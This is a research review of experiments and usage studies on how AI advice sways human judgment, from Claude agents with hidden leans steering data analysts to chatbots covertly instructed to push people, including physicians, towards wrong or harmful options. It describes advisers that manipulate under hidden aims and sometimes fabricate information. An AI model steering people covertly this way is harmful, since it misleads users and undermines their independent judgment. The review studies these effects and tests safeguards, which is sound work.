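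The advisers all ran on GPT-4o. Two had prompts offering 100 points for getting the participant to favour one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best. According to Nonalgorithmic, these advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the preprint's financial scenarios, participants switched to the best option 32% of the time after talking to the neutral adviser, but only about 5% of the time after talking to a biased one. Most participants still called the biased advisers helpful, though slightly fewer than the 97.5% who called the neutral one helpful.

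The 38 points and Anthropic's 72 come from different comparisons, so they can't be compared directly. The flip rate compares two agents that pull in opposite directions, whereas Sabour and colleagues compared a biased adviser with a neutral one. If the Greenfields analysts would have split evenly with a neutral agent, each biased agent moved them 36 points from that split, or 72% of the way to unanimity. The people choosing a fitness tracker had further to move, because fewer people prefer a bad option to begin with. If a quarter of them would have preferred one anyway, a shift of 38 points means that the adviser won over about half of the rest. On these assumptions, the Greenfields agent was more persuasive, as one would expect when neither option is worse than the other.

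Participants had rated the options before they heard from the adviser, so recording an opinion first didn't protect them. But the products were imaginary and unbranded, so few people can have felt strongly about them.

Giving an adviser a list of established influence tactics, such as charm and urgency, didn't reliably increase its effect. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to influence people. However, even the adviser without the list had the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the related vulnerabilities. Neither biased adviser had to be honest, and the one with the tactics made up information in about 4% of its messages in the financial scenarios. Anthropic's trial is better evidence that an agent needs no such methods, because the Greenfields agent had instructions to use only true arguments.

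The tactics may have made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13% for the other biased adviser and nobody for the neutral one. People have much less to notice when an agent argues honestly for a reasonable option, which may be why no Greenfields analyst suspected the coin flip.

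### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They ran three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

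In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot on each of seven puzzles and 121 worked without one. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, told the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

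Participants opened the chatbot on only about 54% of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. The rate for wrong advice is close to the Greenfields follow rate of 86%, but both figures include people who would have given the same answer anyway.

The random assignment allows a fairer comparison. Accuracy was 39.5 points higher on puzzles with a correct chatbot than on puzzles with a wrong one. People opened the chatbot on 54% of puzzles, and it can only have affected those, so its effect on them was about 39.5 ÷ 0.54, or roughly 73 points, almost exactly the Greenfields flip rate. The match is partly luck, since people who choose to open a chatbot are probably readier to follow it, while every Greenfields analyst had to work with the agent. But the puzzle-solvers could have checked each answer with simple arithmetic. People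 evidently follow AI advice this often even when a question has a right answer they could find themselves, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason the analysts did.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

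Unlike Anthropic's trial, this experiment found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice. The two findings on trust don't contradict each other, because this experiment had nearly five times as many people using AI as Anthropic's and its puzzles had right answers.

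In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the share of wrong advice participants rejected rose from 20% to 42%. This gives some support to Lasser's suspicion that people are easier to sway when little is at stake. But the payment and feedback were introduced together, so either could have caused the increase, and nobody could give an analyst that kind of feedback on how to weight farms.

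AI advice also seems to make people much less willing to decline to answer a question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. When the researchers displayed the advice automatically in a later experiment, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones raised the rate only to 7%.

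In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI and without payments got 28% of the answers right and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI they got 10% right and rated it at 76.

A Greenfields analyst could also have suspended judgment, by reporting the estimate under both measures of productivity and leaving the choice to the board. Anthropic's main figures show which of two options each analyst picked, not whether the agent made analysts less likely to consider reporting both.

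### Doctors who received bad advice

The closest parallel with experts is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, in which Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians all worked in neurocritical care and made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymized cases from that field. Each used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones. Experts had defined the correct and harmful options by consensus.

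Physicians made the harmful choice in 2% of decisions when the model steered them well and in 49% when it steered them badly. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Both versions of the model steered physicians toward a particular choice, so these differences of 47 and 58 points resemble the flip rate more closely than Sabour and colleagues' 38 points do. Both are below the flip rate of 72, but these were specialists choosing options that would have harmed a patient. The study apparently had no unaided group, so the 2% does not measure how often the physicians would have made harmful choices on their own.

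With the harmful instructions, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of those reported nothing unusual about the AI. Two physicians suspected systematic steering. The Greenfields analysts understandably noticed nothing, because their agent recommended only reasonable options, but these physicians received bad recommendations and most still missed the pattern.

A smaller trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians trained in AI would catch its mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians had accurate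 advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that the case did not include.

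The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. This 11.6-point gap understates the effect of consulting flawed advice, because only half of the cases contained errors and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the whole gap came from people who consulted it on the three flawed cases, their scores on those cases fell by about 33 points. The score also gave credit for reasoning, so it isn't a count of wrong diagnoses.

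Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so nobody can tell how much it helped. Knowing about AI may not be enough. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026), the Transmitter article that also describes the estate-agent experiment, reports that when people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test, those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

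Seeing the results of their decisions may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. Хусаинов (2026), in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, a Russian news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors treated fictitious patients with an unproven drug, and an AI system told them which patients were likely to respond. After each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. The recoveries contradicted the AI's classification, which was wrong, but many doctors kept following it. An analyst who follows an agent's preference for difference-in-differences will rarely get as much evidence against it.

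### Whether experience helps

Some of the best evidence on how experience affects people's use of AI advice comes from mammography, where researchers know the right answers and can compare radiologists at different career stages. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

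| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Barrit and colleagues, by contrast, found that clinical experience gave no clear protection. One possible reason is that their physicians were using a chatbot, which may reply persuasively when a physician disagrees, whereas a radiologist can simply ignore a suggested grade.

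An older mammography experiment found that detection software can hurt the best readers most. Requarth reports that 50 professionals read cases with and without computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on the image. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. They may have searched the image less thoroughly when the software marked nothing. The size of the effect is uncertain because the group was so small, but an average across all readers can be misleading if a tool helps weak readers with easy cases and hurts strong readers with hard ones, as it may have done here.

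In these experiments, experience can help because an experienced reader sees that the suggestion is wrong. In a judgment call, there is no such mistake to notice, so the mammography results are a poor guide to whether more experienced analysts would have followed the Greenfields agent less.

### Opinionated writing assistants

Writing about a contested social issue is more like a judgment call, because there is no right answer to score. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their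 own opinions had also moved towards that side.

A larger project found similar shifts on subjects people often feel strongly about. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking while receiving biased autocomplete suggestions from an AI. Participants' attitudes moved towards the suggested positions, and neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented this. The results appeared in *Science Advances*, as Dolan (2026) notes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

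Neuroscience News calls the participants "completely unaware" of the influence, but Requarth reports more carefully that most didn't notice it and that most described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. People can find a suggestion balanced and still realise that it affected them, so that description alone would be weak evidence that they were unaware, much like the Greenfields analysts' failure to mention the agent.

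These assistants only suggested the next few words, which the writer could accept or ignore, and never argued for their side. That weakens the idea that the Greenfields agent needed good arguments to have an effect. It also makes the choices an ordinary agent makes by default, without mentioning them, more worrying. If a few suggested words can shift someone's opinion of fracking, an analyst's choice of measure could plausibly shift because the agent has already written the code for one option.

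The writing experiments also measured what people believed after the task, which Anthropic's trial did not. An analyst who accepted yield per operating cost for Greenfields might choose it again on her next project, without any agent, or might forget it within a week. To find out, researchers would have to give the same analysts another task later.

### Experiments in which people ignored advice

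Earlier research on advice found almost the opposite problem. In a typical experiment, people estimate a number, such as the year in which the Suez Canal opened, then see somebody else's estimate and give a final answer. Psychologists measure how much the advice counted with a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 1850, hears an adviser say 1880 and settles on 1859 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the adviser is equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 would usually produce a better answer, because the errors in the two estimates partly cancel. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people generally stayed too close to their own first estimate, a tendency researchers call egocentric discounting. Weights of around 0.3 are common in later experiments.

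People can be especially wary of advice from software. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants see an algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes. Those participants were less willing to rely on the algorithm than people who hadn't seen its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), however, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

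*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed it came from. Aversion to AI is therefore unlikely to protect these doctors from relying too much on its advice, although the result doesn't show that they relied too much on advice from either source.

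Doctors can leave good AI advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians, chosen at random, access to a language model alongside their usual resources. A later review, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained about an eighth of what they might have gained by copying its answers.

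This is hard to reconcile with the Lahore trial, since physicians in both studies could choose whether to consult a model about written cases. The results may differ partly because Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice on three of the cases, whereas the American physicians had to get useful answers out of the model themselves. Some may have asked it narrow questions and never seen its full diagnosis, rather than seeing it and rejecting it.

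A trial in ordinary clinical care also found no sign that doctors copied an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA with notes by physicians whose patients had not. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

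The result is weaker evidence than that, because chance decided whether a physician had the chatbot's help but not what the chatbot recommended. Anthropic used coin flips to avoid this problem. If the chatbot suggested roughly what the physicians would have done anyway, their notes would look the same whether they copied it or ignored it. The result does suggest that the chatbot didn't shift treatment in an unusual direction, which may matter most for patients.

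### Why people discount some advice and follow other advice

The usual explanation for egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own estimate over advice, is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's. The Greenfields analysts were often in the opposite position, because in most decisions the agent spoke first and gave its reasons, when the analyst may have had no opinion yet. The same explanation therefore predicts that these analysts would give the agent a good deal of weight.

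The form of the answer matters too. A weight of 0.3 moves an estimate by a few years, but nobody can choose difference-in-differences by 30%. Suppose that an analyst's initial leaning is a number between −1 (certain of yield per hectare) and +1 (certain of yield per operating cost), and the agent argues for +1. If she gives the agent a weight of 0.3, her leaning becomes:

new leaning = 0.7 × initial leaning + 0.3

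An analyst will choose the agent's option unless her initial leaning was below about −0.43. If analysts' leanings are spread evenly over the whole scale, 71% of them will choose it. If their leanings are weaker, spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, 93% will. The Greenfields follow rate of 86% lies between these figures, so the analysts could have discounted the agent's advice as heavily as people do in the classic experiments and still have followed it most of the time. On this account, the agent was persuasive mainly because the analysts' own views were weak, which fits the finding that those who had stated a preference rejected the agent's option somewhat more often.

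The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment had also seen the algorithm make mistakes. A reasonable recommendation on a judgment call never turns out to be a mistake, so it gives the analyst no reason to lose trust in the agent. The agent can also earn trust by writing code that works, whereas the adviser in an estimation experiment does none of the participant's work.

The effects in the table are on different scales, so a larger number in one row doesn't necessarily mean a stronger influence than in another.

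| Experiment | Who took part | Right answer? | Who speaks first | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | 50 data analysts | No | Usually the agent | 72 points between opposite leans |
| Sabour and colleagues | 233 people | A best option | Participant | Up to 38 points compared with a neutral adviser |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 359 people | Yes | Participant decides whether to ask | 40 points between right and wrong advice |
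| Marcoccia and colleagues, automatic advice | 853 people | Yes | AI | Declining to answer fell from 35% to 1% |
| Barrit and colleagues | 225 physicians | Yes | Open conversation | 47 points more harmful decisions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Yes | Physician decides whether to ask | Score 12 points lower with flawed advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Yes | AI | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions |
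| Jakesch and colleagues | About 1,500 people | No | AI makes suggestions during writing | About twice as likely to argue the assistant's side |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | Yes | Physician decides whether to ask | Score 2 points higher with access, not significant |
| Classic estimation experiments | Mostly lay people | Yes | Participant | Weight of advice often around 0.3 |

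## Observation of people working with AI

Outside experiments, nobody assigns Claude a side, and people bring it their own problems and deadlines. Records of this use can show how common a behaviour is in real tasks, but not what a person would have decided without Claude.

The trial allowed a comparison because it used agents with opposite leans. Ordinary use rarely does, since the agent tends to make the same choices for everyone. A hundred thousand logs of analysts agreeing with the same default would therefore reveal little more than one log about whether the agent shaped their judgment.

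The release of a new model version could serve as a rough substitute. If a release changed Claude's default from yield per hectare to yield per operating cost, and analysts' choices changed in the same week, the model would be the likely cause. Researchers would still have to check that similar people were using it before and after.

### Signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs about reality less accurate, moves her value judgments away from the values she holds, or leads her to act against those values.

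The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could cause it. They rated each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the rating is mild if someone occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a moral question, and severe if they write "I only trust your ethical guidance".

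A smaller Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass on every case except the severe ones.

Anthropic's own summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

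| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

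These low rates are compatible with the trial's 86% because the two studies counted different things. The filter would probably have removed most of the Greenfields sessions as technical work. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself. An analyst who doesn't care how the farms are weighted gives up none of her values by letting the agent choose. The nearest match in their scale is "biased information", which counts as moderate potential for distorted beliefs. But a rater who saw only the transcript wouldn't have known about the coin flip, and would have seen a sensible recommendation supported by true arguments.

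In the trial, the agent raised its preferences without being asked, but users in the flagged conversations usually asked for direction themselves, with questions like "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and that Claude was going along with it.

This conclusion partly follows from the definitions. Two of the three categories cover users who delegate a judgment or an action, so most of the conversations in them contain a user who asked. If Claude had subtly steered someone who hadn't asked, the conversation would probably have rated mild at most on the scale for value judgments. The study shows that people sometimes hand over personal decisions without any pressure, but it is poorly suited to finding cases where the pressure came from the model.

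To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

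The drop in ratings is less informative than it looks, because the researchers recognised many of these cases by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who write that are unlikely to press thumbs up. People who rate conversations may also not be typical users. But the high ratings in the other cases agree with Sabour and colleagues' finding that most people called a biased adviser helpful. A company that waits for complaints will probably miss much of this behaviour.

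In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal matters with Claude, or better models may have reduced complaints about basic failures, so these conversations made up a larger share of what people rated.

Anthropic has since let three outside research groups independently study its usage data. One of them, at Stanford, examined how much control people keep when they work with Claude. According to a news report on the brokerage site Webull, users were especially likely to bring it consequential work when they wanted professional guidance on legal and financial questions, but they generally did not hand the task over entirely. It is reassuring that users still put in effort, but their judgment may not be independent, since the Greenfields analysts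 also stayed involved for about an hour and still mostly chose what the agent favoured.

### "What" and "how" in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the closest observational match to the trial and studies the same tool. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

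All four Greenfields decisions are planning by the classifier's definition, and planning is the part that users supposedly control. Three of the decisions concern *what* the analyst estimates. The fourth, the comparison method, concerns *how*, but the definition of planning includes "which approach to take", and the classifier's examples of execution are smaller matters, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

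The 70% could still be compatible with a high follow rate, depending largely on whom the classifier credits when Claude recommends a method and the user replies "OK". If it credits the user, an analyst could follow the agent on every planning decision and still be counted as having made them all. If it credits Claude, the 70% is better evidence that users choose for themselves, although a user may still be repeating an idea from an earlier session.

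The average also treats all planning decisions as equally important. In an analysis with ten of them, the analyst might decide to use the cooperative's data, drop farms with missing records, include a chart and write for a lay board, and make three similar decisions. Claude might decide on the productivity measure, the comparison method and the weights. The analyst would then have made 70% of the planning decisions, even though Claude made the three most likely to move the estimate across the board's threshold.

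More than half of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code. Only 13% produced analysis or prose, though that share roughly doubled over the period. Someone who wants a booking page for a hair salon probably knows what she wants it to do, and she may have a firmer view on that than a data analyst has on how to weight farms.

Researchers seem to bring methodological questions to AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which advice on methods was among the most common uses of AI in research, after writing code and editing prose. Regular use of coding agents was more than twice as common among doctoral students and postdocs as among tenured professors. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. The survey did not record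 whether they took the advice.

The Claude Code study also compared users by expertise, which the classifier rated from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. Novices reached a "verified success" in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. A verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation that the job was done. A Greenfields analysis could meet that standard with either measure of productivity. The finding therefore shows that expertise helps people get working results from an agent, but not whether it helps them resist the agent's preferences.

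### Twenty professionals thinking aloud

Ma and colleagues ran a think-aloud study with 20 professionals at one large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. The participants had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Job applicants originally had several days to do the same task without AI.

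The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a stand-in from other information. Left to itself, the agent did this in a circular way, an error data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might mark everyone with few meetings and emails as having left, then train a model to predict departures from the number of meetings and emails. Such a model is right over 90% of the time because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but it provides no information about who will actually leave.

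How participants planned the work made a large difference to how much they finished:

| Approach to planning | Participants | Of whom experts | Task completed | Validity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the instructions into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

People who delegated more understood less of what they submitted. Two designers turned in complete notebooks but couldn't explain afterwards how their models worked or say that the data on departures were missing.

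The evidence that delegating more also led to invalid solutions is weaker than the evidence on completion. A gap of 65% to 51% is weak evidence in groups this small, and the difference in validity between participants who understood their work well and those who didn't wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also scored validity only on the parts a participant had reached, so someone who built very little had fewer chances to make a mistake. And participants chose how much to delegate, so those who kept control may have done so because they already knew what to look for.

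Four of the eight experts questioned the agent's work when they reviewed it, and none of the 12 novices did. But three other experts pasted in the instructions and gave the result only a superficial look. One of them handed the job to several subagents, ran out of time before reading the output, and said he usually worked this way: "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of them produced models with label leakage without noticing it. These 11 were four of the six experts in this group and seven of the nine novices, so one more expert with leakage would have made the experts' rate higher than the novices'. The only two participants who spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it were expert data scientists. Expertise seems to have made catching the error possible but not likely, at least within half an hour.

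Trust in AI made even less difference to the quality of the work. Participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their output, but the graders didn't score it any higher.

### Catching errors and making choices

In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, expertise did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's lean. This may be partly because the trial had no real novices, since most of its analysts would have counted as experts compared with a group that included designers.

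But both findings could hold even in very large samples, because the tasks required different things of an expert. Someone who suspects label leakage can list the variables that define a departure and those the model uses to predict one, and see that they overlap. The suspiciously high accuracy is also a warning. An analyst who examines yield per operating cost in the same way will find nothing wrong, and checking more carefully will only make her more certain of it.

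To notice the agent's influence, she would have to ask what else she could reasonably have measured and whether the board would then get different advice. An expert is probably better equipped to answer this because she knows more of the alternatives, but she has no particular reason to ask when the analysis passes every check.

The employee task also involved a choice of this kind, because participants had to decide what should count as leaving. They could count people whose activity stopped for a month, or people whose activity fell sharply and never recovered. The first definition could include someone on parental leave, and the second could include someone who moved to a quieter job. Either could be defensible if the model made its predictions from other information. The graders gave credit for any reasonable definition, so a participant who accepted the agent's idea could score as well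 as one who thought of her own. The scores therefore measure whether participants avoided errors, not whose preference determined the definition.

In the recordings, Ma and colleagues observed that experts tended to make decisions themselves, while novices tended to approve the agent's. Some experts plotted the data themselves before they accepted the agent's description of it. One data scientist feared that the agent's first version would crowd out his own ideas: "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." Doing their own work first could help experts protect their judgment calls as well as catch errors, because they would have a view before the agent offered one. It probably wouldn't protect those calls fully, though, because the Greenfields analysts who had stated a preference often dropped it when the agent disagreed.

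It also takes time. The data scientist who raised this concern understood his work perfectly by the researchers' measure, but completed only an eighth of the task. An analyst with a deadline might not have time to work that way, and her manager would notice the unfinished report more easily than the independent thought behind it.

### What scientists want to keep for themselves

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about how they would want to use agents. Many were happy to hand over repetitive work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They wanted to be able to verify the results, protect confidential data and know who was responsible for AI-assisted findings. Several said they checked an AI's answers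 against the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students.

Most of the safeguards they described would help to catch errors, such as checking whether an agent had followed the methodology they requested. An analyst can make that check only if she requested a methodology, and in the trial the agent usually named its preferred option before the analyst had taken a position. Some scientists worried that a tool would look only for studies supporting the user's favoured hypothesis, whereas the Greenfields agent introduced a preference of its own, often to people who had none.

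Ai2 drew the interviewees from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so they may have thought about these questions more than most scientists have. Interviews also show what people intend to do, which can differ from what they actually do. In the think-aloud study, participants rated how involved they usually were when working with AI on a five-point scale, and the researchers then rated their actual involvement on the same scale. Novices rated themselves about one point too high on average, with seven of the 12 novices overstating their involvement and none understating it. Experts were roughly right on average. One designer described his usual approach as human-led but sent the agent only two prompts during the session, both mostly text pasted from the instructions.

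Some of that gap may be due to the unfamiliar task, since the participants had been rating their normal work. Scientists using an agent in their own field might stick closer to their intentions. But the Greenfields analysts were using methods they knew, and many would probably have told an interviewer beforehand that they would choose the productivity measure themselves.

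## Ways to protect independent judgment, and how well they work

An analyst who wants to choose the productivity measure herself could do so before she opens Claude Code. KIberblick recommends noting which way you lean before writing a prompt, and reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. They also suggest that agents make the best case for each option, and that users be able to see each decision point as the work reaches it. Their trial tested none of these ideas. The evidence comes from other experiments, most of which measured whether people avoided mistakes, not whether they made up their own minds.

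### Writing down a view first

On the farm weights, an analyst might write, "Count every farm equally, because the cooperative exists for all its members." This takes a minute if she already has a view and longer if she has to form one, but the exercise is meant to make her think about a question she would otherwise have skipped.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked for ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy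 effortful thinking benefited more. People who don't enjoy it are also more likely to overrely on AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), so these designs may be less effective for the people who need them more.

Each meal in that experiment had a best swap, so someone who had found it had good reason to keep it when the AI suggested something worse. An analyst who has written down equal weights doesn't have that reason, because the agent's case for weighting by production is sound too.

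The trial gives a rough idea of how much a prior commitment might help. If all the analysts had behaved like those who stated a preference before the agent did, the flip rate would have been about 54 points instead of 72, and the follow rate 77% instead of 86%. Those analysts volunteered their views, so they probably held them more firmly than people asked for one would. But writing down a reason for a view may make it harder to abandon than mentioning it in passing in a chat does.

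The note helps even an analyst who changes her mind, because it shows that she changed it. The questionnaire answers rarely revealed the agent's influence, but readers can see it immediately if her note reads "equal weights" and her report weights by production. If a hundred analysts kept such notes, readers could also count their unaided views and would be less likely to mistake a shared default for a consensus.

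It may be better to collect these views in a plain text box than to have the agent ask for them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of a career-reflection programme in which young adults either talked to a GPT-4o agent or answered nearly the same questions in a survey. In the larger of the programme's two trials, those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful.

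The agent's job included getting participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle and a strategy. In about 15% of cases, they answered its request for a decision without making one, for example by saying "both" or "I don't know". The agent almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but a weaker one than usual. The participants it pressed most often also reported the most doubt at the end, although this may be because indecisive people gave it more occasions to ask.

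An analyst with no opinion on farm weights should be able to say so. If the agent keeps asking, she may give an answer that she barely believes but that looks like a considered judgment in the log.

If the analyst tells the agent her view, the agent may just agree with it. When participants in the career programme took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times more often than it challenged it. An agent that behaved like this would accept her choice of equal weights without mentioning the alternative, and the choice would go unexamined.

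### Hearing the case for both options

An agent that argued both sides of the choice of comparison method would give the strengths of difference-in-differences but also warn about farms that joined after a bad harvest. The analyst could then check the harvests in the years before farms joined. Arguing both sides of the farm weights would lead to a question about what the cooperative is for, which data could not settle.

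Research on explanations suggests that this difference matters. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. They found that explanations can help stop people accepting wrong advice if they make an answer much easier to check, because people then find checking worth the effort. In earlier experiments, explanations had often made little difference. An explanation of difference-in-differences can make checking somewhat easier by pointing to the earlier harvests, but an argument for equal weights can't, since there is nothing to check.

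One-sided explanations may even do harm. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which explanations from language models made people more reliant on the answers and less willing to ask follow-up questions. That would weaken an analyst's best protection, which is to ask what else she could have measured.

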